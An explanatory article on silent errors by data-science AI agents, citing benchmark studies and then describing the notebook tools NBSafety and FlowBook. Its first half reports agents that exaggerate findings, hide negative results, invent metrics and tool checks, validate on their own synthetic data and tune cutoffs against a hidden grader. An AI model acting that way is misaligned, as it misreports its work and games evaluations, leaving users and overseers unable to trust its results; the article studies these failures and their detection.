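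## How often do agents deliver wrong results without checking them?

An unverified output is a number, table or file that an agent reports although nothing has tested whether it is right, or whether it came from the code that the agent names as its source. For example, an agent delivers an unverified output if it trains a model on the table of 1,600 rows and reports the model's accuracy without checking the table's length.

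A result can pass one of these tests and fail the other. The 0.81 labeled as the gradient boosting accuracy was actually the correct accuracy for the logistic regression. The mean of 120.0 in the five-cell notebook came from the code shown but was twice the correct value.

An unverified output may be correct. When it is wrong, it is usually a silent error, or "silent failure" in the survey *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists* (2026). Most measurements count wrong results, because comparing an answer with a reference is easier than establishing that nobody checked it.

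### A join that loses customers

A run without errors is weak evidence, because it shows only that Python could carry out every line. Suppose an agent has 1,000 past loans in one table and customers' incomes in another:

```python
# Cell 3
data = loans.merge(incomes, on="customer_id")

# Cell 4
print(data["repaid"].mean())
```

By default, `merge` keeps only the rows whose customer appears in both tables. Here 200 customers never stated an income, so `incomes` has no row for them and the join drops their loans:

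| Customers | Loans | Repaid | Share repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income on file | 800 | 720 | 90% |
| No income on file | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 800 | 80% |

Cell 4 prints 0.9, even in a clean run, but the true share is 0.8. Python raises no exception because dropping unmatched rows is often intentional. If the agent then trains a model, its validation rows come from the same 800 loans, so the validation score can't reveal that the riskiest group is missing. Printing the number of rows before and after the join would reveal the missing rows.

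*AgenticDataBench* (Sun, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested four harnesses, each with three language models, on 344 data-science tasks with an average of 6.4 data files each. Aligning and merging data was among the skills on which agents scored lowest. In 11 of the 12 combinations, between 88% and 97% of the agent's steps ran successfully, but overall scores were only 32% to 47%. The twelfth combination, Codex with Kimi K2.5, had the lowest share of successful steps, 59.5%, and the highest score, 48.8%. Sun and colleagues explain that it tried many approaches and used the errors to improve them. The share of steps that run is therefore a poor guide to whether the answer is right.

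The failures fall into ten categories. The harness can detect three of them: exceeding the limits for the whole task, exceeding the time limit for one step, and failing to repair an error. The other seven are kinds of work: handling file formats, preprocessing, manipulating tables, analysis, modelling, visualisation, and general skills such as database queries. Data analysis accounted for the largest share of failures, although it was not the work that tasks required most often. These failures often arose when agents validated data, summarised it or calculated statistics. Fewer than 0.6% of tasks exceeded the overall limits, and giving agents more steps or time did not significantly improve their scores.

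### Agents on 100 research tasks

In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) give the broadest diagnosis of unsupported results. They turned published papers and existing benchmark problems into 100 research tasks and ran eight combinations of harness and model on each, for a total of 800 runs. The models included Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The agent had to plan a study, search the literature, write and run code, analyse the results, write a report and review it. Seventy of the tasks were open-ended, and the other 30 had a score to improve.

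A second agent, running on Claude Opus 5, then inspected the code, logs, data and report from each run and looked for 45 patterns of failure. One run could show many of them:

| Pattern | What the agent did | Runs, out of 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected flaw | Named a serious flaw in its own review but did not fix it | 660 (82.5%) |
| Overclaiming | Exaggerated its findings and concealed negative results or failed attempts | 625 (78.1%) |
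| Code that differs from the method | Described a method that its code did not carry out | 577 (72.1%) |
| Circular validation | Tested a model on synthetic data of its own making, or relied on a shortcut | 552 (69.0%) |
| Untraceable claim | Made a claim that no code or log supports | 484 (60.5%) |
| Invented result | Made up a metric, table or chart | 125 (15.6%) |
| Grader-fitting or leakage | Fitted its work to the grader, leaked test data or picked out the best results | 81 (10.1%) |

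In one case of overclaiming, an agent reported a 9.8-fold improvement between two object detectors that scored 0.015 and 0.150. The ratio is correct, but a usable detector needs to score well above 0.5, so neither one works.

In a case of circular validation, the agent was supposed to learn from noisy observations how a simple model of the atmosphere behaves. Instead, it wrote the model's known equations into its program, with the same constant, 8, used to generate the data. Its code estimated the constant from the observations as 8.004 but then used exactly 8. The prediction error was 0.0, which no method that learned from noisy data could achieve.

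An untraceable claim can be a single number. An agent reported that removing half the connections in a small neural network cut its energy use to about 596 picojoules. The results file from the same run gave 1,191.4 picojoules, the same as before the removal. The agent had halved the figure in its text because it assumed the hardware would skip the removed connections.

Agents can deliver bad results even after checking them, as the first row of the table shows. In that run, an agent reported that a simple method for forecasting a building's heating and cooling load beat a neural network by 22.4%. The neural network had barely learned anything, with an R² of 0.076, where 0 means no better than always predicting the average. In its own review, the agent called the headline finding "uninterpretable", but it left the 22.4% in the abstract. Retraining the network would have taken little compute.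 Fei and colleagues point out that nothing in these systems requires agents to revise the report in response to the review.

The percentages probably overstate how often a careful reader would object. Fei and colleagues told the judging agent to find 25 to 40 issues in most runs, and when a draft failed an automatic quality check, the next attempt had to contain at least five more. These rules strongly encouraged the agent to find fault, and the average run ended up with about 16 of the 45 patterns.

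The judge agreed fairly well with three experts who labelled 50 of the runs. About 85% of the patterns it flagged matched the experts' labels, and it found about 81% of the patterns they had flagged. But these are averages over all the patterns, so the accuracy of the 78.1% for overclaiming or the 69.0% for circular validation is unknown. The two rates are better evidence that most runs showed these patterns than of exactly how many did, and a flagged run did not necessarily have a wrong main result.

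The main improvement in better models was that they invented results less often. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 each invented results in 3 of 100 runs, compared with 36 for Qwen3.7 Max. Overclaiming and circular validation were among the ten most frequent patterns for every model.

### What experts found in the reports

*DMAIC-Bench* (2026) has a smaller sample but relies on human experts. Its tasks contain decision points where the evidence is invalid and the agent should stop the analysis. Experts audited reports at 40 such points, drawn from 12 cases and 11 agents. After weighting to match the full set, agents acted on invalid evidence in their reports at an estimated 47% of the points they reached (interval 31% to 61%).

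The audit also shows that a mistake in the analysis does not always end up in the report. In 17 of 32 sampled cases where the agent took the wrong route, the report drew a forbidden conclusion or recommended a disqualified action. In the other 15, the report left out the invalid number or replaced it with something the experts accepted.

Human review can miss this kind of error too. *Comparative Analysis of Agent Evaluation Frameworks* (2026) describes nine answers from business analytics agents that a human reviewer passed but that were reclassified as failures after an automated evaluation. In four of them, the agent called forecasts "well-calibrated" although the numbers showed a systematic bias. The other five are more debatable, because the agent used the wrong filter in a database query but still got correct results.

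### The same mistake in every repeat

A study of clinical data shows why repeating the work with a fresh agent is a weak check. In *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a public dataset on treatment for an eye disease that damages central vision, and used a published analysis of the same data as the reference. In nine of the 27 runs, the agent only proposed research questions. The other 18 required a full analysis, and one of them failed completely.

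In nine of the analysis runs, the agent received the aims and wrote its own plan. The first analysis should have included 5,978 eyes, as the reference analysis did, but seven of the nine runs included 5,794. In six of those seven, all independent sessions, Wu and colleagues traced the 184 missing eyes to the same mistake, a strict inequality that excluded them.

The main estimate didn't reveal the error, because the median time for patients to reach good vision was 2.03 or 2.04 years in every completed run, with or without the 184 eyes. The model's general knowledge didn't help either, although it could recall the published figure of 5,978 when the researchers asked it separately, without any files.

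In the other nine runs, the agent received a detailed plan, and the number of eyes was right in seven of the eight runs that were completed. But the agent included the number of injections in a statistical model, although the plan said to leave it out and explained why. In the reference analysis, every five extra letters a patient could read at the start raised the rate of reaching good vision by 43%. In four of the completed runs, the estimate was 22% to 26%.

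The agent copied numbers from its logs into its text accurately in nearly all runs, so most of the wrong numbers came from errors in the calculations. In one exception, a script crashed and the agent reported numbers from a corrected rerun without mentioning the rerun. A reader who ran the script named in the summary would have got a crash instead of the reported numbers. Clinicians reviewed the 17 longer written summaries and found 8 fully satisfactory, 7 with minor problems, and 2 with clinically meaningful errors.

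All the runs used one model and one dataset that people had already cleaned. In a third of them, the model worked through a chat interface that could not run scripts by itself, so those runs are closer to coding assistance than to agent work. The six identical mistakes came from both the chat runs and the other runs.

### Silent errors in bug reports

Bug reports give a view of agents in ordinary use. In *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) started with 32,373 GitHub issues from two coding agents, Codex and Gemini CLI, and two frameworks for building agents, LangChain and CrewAI. They narrowed these down to 3,037 bug reports with enough discussion to analyse, and read all of them. In 255, the bug appeared only when the language model responded in a particular way and the harness handled the response badly.

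Silent errors were the largest group, with 108 of the 255 bugs, or 42%. There were also 71 crashes, 34 visible error messages, 33 loops of repeated attempts and 9 hangs. The share of silent errors varied widely, from 56 of 82 bugs in Codex to 5 of 47 in LangChain, where most bugs were crashes.

In one Codex report, the agent said it had started a web application, opened the browser's developer tools and inspected a network request. The user had never given it access to those tools, and the harness had no record of the calls. An invented check may be worse than a missing one because it gives the reader a reason not to check the result. The case resembles the o3 run in IDA-Bench that reported an accuracy without writing any code.

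The 42% is a share of bug reports, not of agent runs. It may well be too low even for bugs of this type, because users notice crashes but can miss silent errors, which then go unreported. An audit of failed runs doesn't depend on users noticing errors. In one such audit, *Fail Loudly* (2026) found normal-looking but wrong output in 405 of 580 runs that had scored zero.

### Faulty work that scores well

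A high benchmark score does not rule out these errors, some of which raise the score. The best-known cause of inflated scores is leakage, in which the model receives information from the test data or information that would be unavailable in real use.

Suppose an agent must predict, on the day patients enter hospital, which of them will develop an infection. The hospital compiled the data afterwards, and one column records whether the patient received antibiotics during the stay. Of 1,000 test patients, 100 developed an infection. Ninety of those received antibiotics, as did 45 of the other 900.

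A model that predicts an infection for everyone who received antibiotics is right about 945 of 1,000 patients (90 with infections and 855 without), or 94.5%. But on the day of admission, nobody has received antibiotics, so the model would flag no one and miss all 100 infections. Testing on held-out patients doesn't reveal the problem because their rows also contain the antibiotics column.

*LeakBench* (2026) tests for this kind of leakage in clinical prediction by letting agents choose which columns to use. It notes that the agent has legitimate access to the data and the scoring code works as designed, but the objective is incomplete. An agent that only tries to raise the score has an incentive to keep a leaking column.

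Whether a benchmark catches a fault depends on where the fault lies:

| Fault | Agent's own validation score | Benchmark's hidden-test score |
|---|---|---|
| Appending the same rows three times before splitting | Too high | Realistic |
| Using a column recorded after the prediction date | Too high | Too high, if the test data has the column |
| Choosing settings by their hidden-test score | Unaffected | Too high |

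Fei and colleagues give an example of the last fault. In a task on detecting network attacks, an agent wrote a script that sent its predictions to the grading service using one cutoff after another and kept the cutoff with the best hidden-test accuracy. The log contains 128 calls to the grading service.

Picking the model with the best test score can overstate accuracy by chance alone. Suppose 20 models each get 70% of new cases right and make their mistakes independently. On a test set of 200 rows, their scores have a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or 3.2 percentage points. The best of the 20 scores will typically be about 1.9 standard deviations above the average, at 76%, although that model is no better than the others. The gain from chance would be smaller when picking among cutoffs for the same model, because different cutoffs make many of the same mistakes.

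Grader-fitting or leakage occurred in 81 runs and overclaiming in 625, but only 30 of the 100 tasks, or 240 runs, had a score to improve. If all 81 cases came from those runs, the rate would be about one in three.

Ordinary coding mistakes can also raise a score. In one of Wu and colleagues' runs, the agent split the patients' follow-up into too many intervals, producing 83,088 rows instead of 35,949. The model's concordance, which measures how well it ranks patients by when they reach an outcome, was 0.867, compared with the reference value of 0.749. Someone choosing between the analyses by concordance would have picked the wrong one. In the same run, the agent also reported an effect in the wrong direction and wrote a confident explanation for it.

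A language model that scores written reports can give full marks to flawed work. In Fei and colleagues' study, one report received full marks although it described a cross-check of 44 passages that the code never performed. Another received full marks although the agent's own review had called the report's central comparison partly circular.

*Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) reported leakage, misuse of metrics and selection of results after the fact in two open-source research systems. Some newer benchmarks try to block such shortcuts. After a pilot exposed several, *Automating ML for Science* (2026) isolated the agent from the hidden test data and had a separate agent compute the score with standard code. This should stop an agent from tuning its settings on the test data, but it would not help with a column like the antibiotics one if the test data also contained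 it.

### Session state or wrong choices

None of these studies separates errors caused by session state from wrong choices of data, method or metric. None of Fei and colleagues' 45 patterns specifically covers stale variables, repeated transformations or partial execution. The nearest one, found in 206 of the 800 runs, combines unhandled errors, numerical overflow and unseeded random numbers. Sun and colleagues' ten categories don't separate session-state errors either, although one of their harnesses, Smolagents, works like a notebook and keeps loaded data between steps. If an agent in Smolagents had analysed a stale table, the failure would probably count as a data analysis error.

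Chen and colleagues describe a case of lost state, but what was lost was part of the transcript. After Codex compacted the transcript, the summary omitted the agent's earlier edits, and the agent made a new plan as if it had just started.

Wu and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They read the code of every run whose numbers differed from the reference, and the causes they list are mistakes in the code or the text, such as the strict inequality and the extra variable. Leftover values probably don't explain why 184 eyes were missing in six separate sessions, because the same accident would have to happen six times.

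Some errors are hard to assign to either group. One of Fei and colleagues' agents was measuring the accuracy of weather forecasts on a grid of 240 longitudes and 121 latitudes. Its code stopped with an error about mismatched dimensions, and the agent corrected the numerator of a formula but still divided by 121 instead of 240. This made every forecast error √(240/121), or 1.41, times too large, so the agent reported 37.9 metres instead of 26.9. The mistake began with a failed run, but it didn't involve a leftover value, and a clean run would print 37.9 again.

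For many of the other cases, a clean run would help to show whether session state was to blame.

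## How can a running notebook detect stale or order-dependent results?

A clean run can show that leftover values affected a result, but it may take hours, and the agent may act on a wrong number before the run finishes. It is better to catch the problem while the session is running.

### What execution counts miss

The easiest clue to check is the execution count that Jupyter saves with each code cell. nbformat allows one value per cell, a whole number or `null`. According to Jupyter's *Type alias ExecutionCount*, `null` means the cell hasn't run. A `null` above cells that have run is worth inspecting, because a clean run will execute that cell for the first time.

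Gaps in the execution counts are harder to interpret. In the notebook with the repeated append, the counts were 1, 4 and 5 because the second cell ran three times. They would have been the same if the agent had printed some column names in two cells that it later deleted, then appended the rows once. The table would then have had the correct 1,200 rows instead of 1,600.

Gaps in execution counts are normal. Titov, Grotov and colleagues (2025), in *Observing Fine-Grained Changes in Jupyter Notebooks During Development Time*, logged more than 100 hours of notebook work by 11 students and 9 professionals. The log contains 2,655 cells and 9,207 executions. A saved notebook keeps at most one count per cell, so it could keep the counts of at most 29% of those executions.

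Execution counts also don't show whether a cell was edited but not rerun, as with the edit that left the outdated accuracy of 0.91 in place. The counts restart at 1 when the kernel restarts, so one file can mix counts from different sessions.

Jupyter's Python kernel keeps a better record than the notebook does, in a separate history file containing the code and number of every execution. Macke and colleagues used such files to replay their 666 sessions. The files don't show which cell each piece of code came from, so the researchers treated two pieces as versions of the same cell if their text was at least 80% alike.

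### Warning about stale values with NBSafety

Macke and colleagues built NBSafety, a replacement for Jupyter's Python kernel, to apply their timestamp rule automatically. Some other systems, such as marimo, automatically rerun dependent cells, but NBSafety only warns users and lets them decide what to do.

While a cell runs, NBSafety traces each statement and records which values went into each result. After `b = a + 1`, for example, `b` depends on `a`, and after `b += c` it also depends on `c`. When the cell finishes, NBSafety checks the code of each cell in the notebook for variables that running it would use before reassigning them. If any of those variables is stale, NBSafety highlights that cell as unsafe before anyone runs it. It also highlights the cells that would update the stale variable.

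NBSafety would have helped the agent that lowered its cutoff from 0.5 to 0.3 and reran cells 5 and 7 but not cell 6. As soon as cell 5 finished, NBSafety would have marked cell 7 as unsafe, because cell 7 prints the mean of the stale variable `flagged`. It would also have suggested running cell 6, which recomputes `flagged`. Running cell 6 before cell 7 gives the correct mean of 0.75.

NBSafety monitors code as it runs because reading the code often doesn't show whether it changes the data. *CRABS* (Li, McPhillips and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples from pandas, the standard Python library for tables. Python's grammar does not distinguish `phone_data.dropna(inplace=True)`, which changes the table, from `phone_data.truncate(before=1, after=3)`, which returns part of the table and leaves the original unchanged.

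A language model can often resolve ambiguous cases using its knowledge of the library. Li and colleagues gave one 1,425 such cases from 50 popular Kaggle notebooks, and it resolved 98% of them correctly. But a notebook contains many such cases, so the complete map of data passing between cells was exactly right for only 37 of the 50 notebooks. The method also assumes that each cell runs once, in order, so it can't detect changes caused by rerunning cells.

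NBSafety can also miss changes, and Macke and colleagues promise only best-effort detection. To save time, it traces each statement in a loop only once. If a loop sums entries from a list, NBSafety records only that the total depends on the first entry used, so it can miss later changes to the others. It also assumes that library functions don't change the objects they receive. A call such as `np.random.shuffle(rows)`, which reorders `rows` in place, breaks that assumption.

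The tracking slows execution. Replaying all 666 sessions took 5,840 seconds with NBSafety and 3,150 without it, and the median slowdown was 44% among sessions longer than five seconds.

The replayed sessions offer some evidence that NBSafety's suggestions are useful. The users worked in ordinary Jupyter and couldn't see the suggestions, yet they were about nine times as likely to rerun a cell that NBSafety had just begun to suggest as a cell picked at random. The evidence that people avoid unsafe cells is weaker. On average, users ran these cells 0.30 times as often as random ones, but in most sessions nobody ran an unsafe cell, so those sessions counted as zero in the average. In the remaining sessions, the difference could be due to chance.

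Dependency records can also help a language model find a bug. *ChatDBG* (2024) describes a debugger in which the model can retrieve all the earlier cells that contributed to a variable. The debugger gets these records from ipyflow, a later tool by some of the researchers behind NBSafety.

A timestamp rule can't detect the repeated append, however. Each run of `train = pd.concat([train, extra])` makes `train` newer than `extra`, so the rule never flags `train` as stale, no matter how many copies of `extra` it contains.

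### What FlowBook requires of each cell

FlowBook, the Jupyter plugin from Freund and colleagues, catches repeated changes as well as stale values. Its aim is output consistency, which has an exact definition. Let *C*₁ to *C*ₙ be the notebook's cells from top to bottom, and *O*₁ to *O*ₙ the outputs now recorded under them. The notebook is output consistent if there are memory states *S*₀ to *S*ₙ such that *S*₀ is empty and, for every *i* from 1 to *n*:

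running *C*ᵢ in state *S*ᵢ₋₁ can produce output *O*ᵢ and state *S*ᵢ.

The definition uses "can" to allow for random numbers. It covers only outputs, so the final state *S*ₙ does not have to match what the kernel currently holds in memory.

Checking this directly would require a clean run. FlowBook instead enforces a stricter property, rerun consistency, which it can check from a record of what each cell read and wrote. For cell *i*, the read set *R*ᵢ contains everything in memory that the cell read without having written it first, and the write set *W*ᵢ contains everything it wrote. The cell `x = 0; x = x + 1` has an empty read set because it writes `x` before reading it.

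These sets contain variables and individual columns of pandas tables, so two cells can work on different columns of one table without a conflict.

FlowBook accepts a run of cell *i* only if four conditions hold:

| Condition | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| NoReadAndWrite | *R*ᵢ ∩ *W*ᵢ = ∅ | The cell does not overwrite anything it has read |
| WriteAboveRead | *R*ᵢ ⊆ *W*₁ ∪ … ∪ *W*ᵢ₋₁ | Cells above it have written everything it reads |
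| NoReadAboveWrite | *R*ᵢ ∩ (*W*ᵢ₊₁ ∪ … ∪ *W*ₙ) = ∅ | It does not read anything that a cell below it writes |
| NoWriteBelowRead | *W*ᵢ ∩ (*R*₁ ∪ … ∪ *R*ᵢ₋₁) = ∅ | It does not overwrite anything that a cell above it reads |

"Above" and "below" refer to a cell's position in the notebook, not to when it ran.

Several of the earlier mistakes each break one of these rules. The repeated append breaks NoReadAndWrite the first time it runs, because it both reads and writes `train`. A cell that uses a variable left over from a deleted cell breaks WriteAboveRead. The notebook that reused the name `mean` breaks NoWriteBelowRead at cell 9, which overwrites the average age that cell 4 reads.

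NoReadAboveWrite and NoWriteBelowRead both forbid a lower cell from writing what a higher cell reads. FlowBook needs both rules because it checks only the cell that has just run. Suppose cell 4 reads `mean` and cell 9 writes it. FlowBook detects the problem when it checks whichever cell runs second.

### The air-quality example

In Freund and colleagues' main example, a scientist analyses readings of PM2.5, a measure of fine particles in the air. The code looks roughly like this:

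```python
# Cell A
df = pd.read_csv("sensor.csv")

# Cell B
print(df["pm25"].mean())

# Cell C, added later
df["pm25"] = df["pm25"] * 1.8

# Cell D
df["pm25"].plot()
```

The scientist runs cells A, B and D, finds that the sensor needs calibrating and adds cell C. In ordinary Jupyter, running cell C changes a raw reading of 10 to 18. If the scientist then revises the gain to 1.85 and reruns the cell, the reading becomes 18 × 1.85 = 33.3, when it should be 10 × 1.85 = 18.5. Rerunning the plot doesn't fix the error, because the plot uses whatever values are in the column.

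FlowBook blocks cell C on its first run. The cell reads `df` and its `pm25` column, and it writes `pm25`:

- *R*_C ∩ *W*_C contains `pm25`, so the cell fails NoReadAndWrite. This is the condition that prevents the 33.3, because it rejects a cell that would multiply its own earlier result.
- *W*_C ∩ *R*_B also contains `pm25`, so the cell fails NoWriteBelowRead. Cell B printed the mean of the raw readings, and rerunning it after the calibration would give a different mean.

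The other two conditions hold because cell A wrote everything that cell C reads and no cell below C writes anything. FlowBook restores the reading to 10 and reports the violations.

The repair is to write the calibrated values to a new column, `df["pm25_cal"] = df["pm25"] * 1.8`, and plot that column in cell D. Cell C still reads `pm25` but no longer changes it, so all four conditions hold and every rerun starts from the raw reading:

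| Step | Ordinary Jupyter, `pm25` | FlowBook, `pm25` | FlowBook, `pm25_cal` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load the data | 10 | 10 | – |
| Run cell C with a gain of 1.8 | 18 | 10 (run blocked) | – |
| Rewrite cell C with a new column and run it | – | 10 | 18 |
| Change the gain to 1.85 and rerun cell C | 33.3 | 10 | 18.5 |

### How FlowBook marks cells as stale

After the gain changes to 1.85, the plot in cell D still shows the old values. FlowBook handles this by marking every cell as clean or stale. New and edited cells are stale until they run successfully, so FlowBook detects edits that the execution counts don't show.

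Running a cell can make cells below it stale, which Freund and colleagues call forward staleness. After cell *i* runs, FlowBook marks a lower cell *j* as stale if

(*W*ᵢ ∪ *W*′ᵢ) ∩ (*R*ⱼ ∪ *W*ⱼ) ≠ ∅

where *W*ᵢ is what cell *i* wrote on its previous run and *W*′ᵢ is what it wrote this time. In the air-quality notebook, cell C writes `pm25_cal` and cell D reads it, so cell D becomes stale. The formula includes *W*ⱼ because rerunning a higher cell can replace a value that a lower cell was supposed to have the last word on.

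A cell above can also become stale, when an edited cell stops writing something. Consider three cells:

```python
# Cell 1
rate = 0.1

# Cell 2
rate = 0.5

# Cell 3
print(rate)
```

Cell 3 prints 0.5. An agent then changes cell 2 to `steps = 100`, so it no longer sets `rate`, and reruns it. The kernel still has a `rate` of 0.5, but a clean run would now print 0.1. FlowBook marks cell 1 as stale (backward staleness) because it is the nearest cell above that writes `rate`, and rerunning it will restore 0.1. FlowBook also marks cell 3, which reads `rate`.

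Unlike NBSafety, FlowBook marks cells stale one step at a time. In the cutoff example, rerunning cell 5 makes cell 6 stale but leaves cell 7 clean, because cell 7 reads only `flagged`, which hasn't changed yet. Cell 7 becomes stale once cell 6 has run.

An agent therefore has to check the status of the whole notebook, not just the cell it quotes. This also applies to the logistic regression whose accuracy appeared under the gradient boosting label. The cell that printed 0.81 could be clean even though the edited training cell would still be stale, because it never ran successfully.

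### Checkpoints and rollback

FlowBook handles each run as follows:

1. Before the cell runs, FlowBook saves a copy of the kernel's variables, called a checkpoint.
2. While the cell runs, FlowBook records which variables and columns it reads.
3. Afterwards, FlowBook compares the variables with the checkpoint to find everything that changed, including changes made inside library code. If the four conditions hold, it keeps the new values and updates the status of other cells. Otherwise it restores the checkpoint and names the violation.

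FlowBook compares values before and after a cell runs, so it doesn't need NBSafety's assumption about library functions. For example, it would detect that `np.random.shuffle(rows)` had reordered `rows`. FlowBook also saves and restores files that a cell writes.

A notebook can copy everything before each cell runs without duplicating all the data in memory. Pandas can let a table and its copy share memory until one of them changes. For neural networks, FlowBook copies the parts that can change and shares the rest.

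FlowBook finds a violation only after the cell has finished, so if an agent spends 50 minutes training a network in a cell that breaks a rule, FlowBook will discard the result. A warning before the run, like those from NBSafety or a crash predictor, would avoid wasting that time.

### What the proof guarantees

Freund and colleagues proved three properties of these rules in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check:

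- **Preservation:** However the user runs, edits, inserts, deletes or moves cells, every cell marked clean still satisfies the four conditions, and running it again can reproduce its recorded output.
- **Output consistency:** If every cell is clean, the notebook is output consistent.
- **Progress:** Running the first stale cell again and again eventually stops. Either every cell is then clean, or FlowBook has reached a cell that breaks a rule or raises an error.

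The second property holds because the inputs a clean cell has in memory are those it would receive in a clean run, so it can produce the same output. WriteAboveRead ensures that cells above it wrote everything it read. NoReadAndWrite and NoReadAboveWrite ensure that neither the cell nor any cell below it writes to those inputs. Applying this argument from the top cell down covers the whole notebook.

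Progress toward a consistent notebook requires cells to be deterministic, meaning that a cell always reads and writes the same things when given the same inputs. Otherwise, two cells that randomly choose which variable to write could keep making each other stale forever. In Freund and colleagues' tests, 5 of 999 cells did not repeat their reads and writes exactly, but running the first stale cell still led to a consistent notebook every time.

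The proof covers the rules, not the plugin's Python code. It assumes that the read and write sets are complete, so a bug in the tracking could still let a wrong output through. The formal model also doesn't cover a cell that stops partway at an ordinary error. The guarantee holds after partial execution only if the software undoes the failed cell's changes, as it does for a blocked cell.

### Results on 61 notebooks

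To find out how common violations are, Freund and colleagues took 61 top-voted notebooks from Kaggle's monthly beginner-friendly competitions between January and June 2025. They chose only notebooks that used public data and ran without error in under an hour. They ran each one from top to bottom with blocking turned off.

FlowBook flagged 203 of the 999 cells, spread over 48 notebooks. All the outputs were still consistent because each cell had run once and in order. To see whether the flagged cells could do harm, the researchers reran each one along with every cell below it. If a flagged cell had overwritten something that a higher cell reads, they also tried rerunning the higher cell.

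| What the reruns did | Flagged cells | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Changed a visible output or a saved file | 126 | 62% |
| Changed values in memory but no visible output | 43 | 21% |
| Rewrote the same values | 23 | 11% |
| Nothing harmful, because FlowBook had raised a false alarm | 11 | 5% |

In 83 of the 126 cases, the flagged cell's own output changed, so someone watching that cell might have noticed. In 29, only a later output or a file changed, and in 14 the change appeared in a cell further up. The 62% is a lower bound because the researchers did not try every possible order.

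A user would probably find more than 5% of the warnings unnecessary. Cells that rewrite the same values, such as `df = df.dropna()`, break the rule, but rerunning them can't make an output wrong. Counting these with the false alarms gives 34 of 203 warnings, or 17%.

A flagged cell does damage only when someone reruns it or a cell above it, so the 62% also isn't the share of sessions that go wrong. But reruns are common. In Titov and colleagues' logs, 39% of moves from one execution to the next were reruns of the same cell. People mostly reran cells to fix, debug or tidy code rather than to explore data, and agents often resend cells for the same reasons.

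The violations fell into four categories:

| Category | Example | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|
| In-place variable reassignment | `train = pd.concat([train, extra])` | Store the result under a new name |
| Invalid mutation | Calling `model.fit(X, y)` in a later cell than the one that created `model` | Combine the two cells, or change a copy |
| Reusing a variable for different purposes | `model` refers to one model and later to another | Give each model its own name |
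| Diagnostic inspection before mutation | `df.info()`, followed by a cell that changes `df` | Move the inspection below the change |

In-place reassignment and invalid mutation were the most common problems. FlowBook prevents invalid mutation by prohibiting a cell from altering an object that an earlier cell created. This rule would block the Keras notebook that built a network in one cell and trained it in the next.

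FlowBook added a median delay of 26 milliseconds per cell, while Jupyter needs 100 to 200 milliseconds to run even a trivial cell. The delay was under half a second for 98% of cells. It depends on how much data is in memory, not on how long the cell runs. For cells that took over a minute, FlowBook added at most 0.41% to the running time.

Very large objects are the exception and can cause delays of over a second. When the researchers repeatedly reran cells, 48 reruns were delayed that long, 25 of them in one notebook with a 4.3-gigabyte matrix. Peak memory use rose by a median of 4.8%, but by at least 57% in the most affected 5% of notebooks.

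### Repairs by an AI agent

Freund and colleagues then used an agent, Claude Code, to fix the notebooks. They gave it the rules, examples of violations and repairs from each category, and tools for editing cells. The agent fixed one violation at a time and reran the affected cells, trying again if its change caused an error or a new violation.

A second agent read each repair to judge whether the code still did the same thing, and the researchers' software compared the new outputs with the originals. In the first round, 41 of the 48 notebooks passed both checks. The reviewing agent rejected one repair and the output comparison rejected six, but all seven notebooks passed in the next round. The researchers also inspected every change themselves. The repairing agent eventually fixed all 203 cells, and the median attempt took 14 seconds, plus the time to rerun the code.

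This is good evidence that agents can follow FlowBook's rules when they are given the rules and can check their work. It doesn't show how much FlowBook would help an agent during its own analysis, because these were finished notebooks that people had written.

The six rejected outputs are also a reason to keep an automatic comparison. The reviewing agent judged only from the code and missed differences that running the repaired notebook exposed.

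### What FlowBook cannot handle

FlowBook cannot copy some objects, including open files, matplotlib figures and generators (objects that produce their items one at a time). It leaves these out of the checkpoint, shows a warning and blocks any later cell that reads them. An agent that creates a generator to stream a large file would have to use it in the same cell.

Only one cell in the test was affected, but the researchers had already merged two cells that shared part of a figure, because FlowBook couldn't otherwise finish that notebook. They had also fixed several pandas operations that worked incorrectly with shared memory.

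The limits on in-place changes affect more code. FlowBook requires a cell to assign a whole column at once, so it rejects a single correction such as `train.loc[17, "label"] = 1`. It also treats a list or dictionary as one item. Suppose an agent creates a dictionary called `results` and adds each model's score from a different cell:

```python
# Cell 6
results["baseline"] = 0.81

# Cell 9
results["boosted"] = 0.84
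```

FlowBook would block both cells, although rerunning them is harmless. The agent would have to store each score in its own variable and build the dictionary in one cell at the end.

Inspecting data can cause conflicts too. If an early cell prints `df.columns`, a later cell that adds a column changes what the early one would print if rerun. Data analysts often inspect data this way, so FlowBook lets them mark a cell with `%diagnostic` to exempt it from checking. The exemption has no safeguards, so if an agent marks the cell that prints its model's accuracy as diagnostic, FlowBook gives no guarantee about that number.

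The test notebooks may also differ from agent sessions. All 61 notebooks analysed tabular data for public competitions, and people had probably cleaned them up before publishing them. An agent's working session contains more failed attempts and abandoned ideas, so violations may be more common there.

FlowBook's rules also depend on cell positions, but many harnesses only add new code at the end of the notebook. In the loan example, an agent defined `prepare` in cell 2, used it to train a model in cell 3 and wrote a different version in cell 8. FlowBook would block cell 8 because cell 3 reads `prepare`. If the agent can edit cell 2, it can make the change there, and FlowBook will mark cell 3 as stale when cell 2 reruns. If it can only add code, it has to choose a new name, such as `prepare_test`. The code would then pass every check but still prepare the training and test tables differently.

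### Why a consistent notebook can still be wrong

FlowBook compares a notebook with a clean run of the same code, so it can't detect a mistake that the clean run would repeat. The join that silently dropped 200 customers' loans writes its result to a new variable and satisfies all four conditions. If the scientist in the air-quality example typed a gain of 1.85 but the sensor's manual gave 1.58, the calibrated column would be wrong, but every cell would still count as clean.

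An automatic repair can also preserve an error. In the five-cell notebook that doubled and then tripled its scores, FlowBook would flag the cells that overwrite `scores`, and an agent could fix the violations by giving each step a new variable name. But Freund and colleagues' procedure accepts a repair only if the outputs stay the same, so an accepted repair would still print the wrong mean of 120.

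The staleness rules also don't detect changes made outside the notebook, because they respond only to running, editing, moving and deleting cells. If an agent corrects `train.csv` with a separate shell command, no rule marks the cell that loaded the old file as stale.

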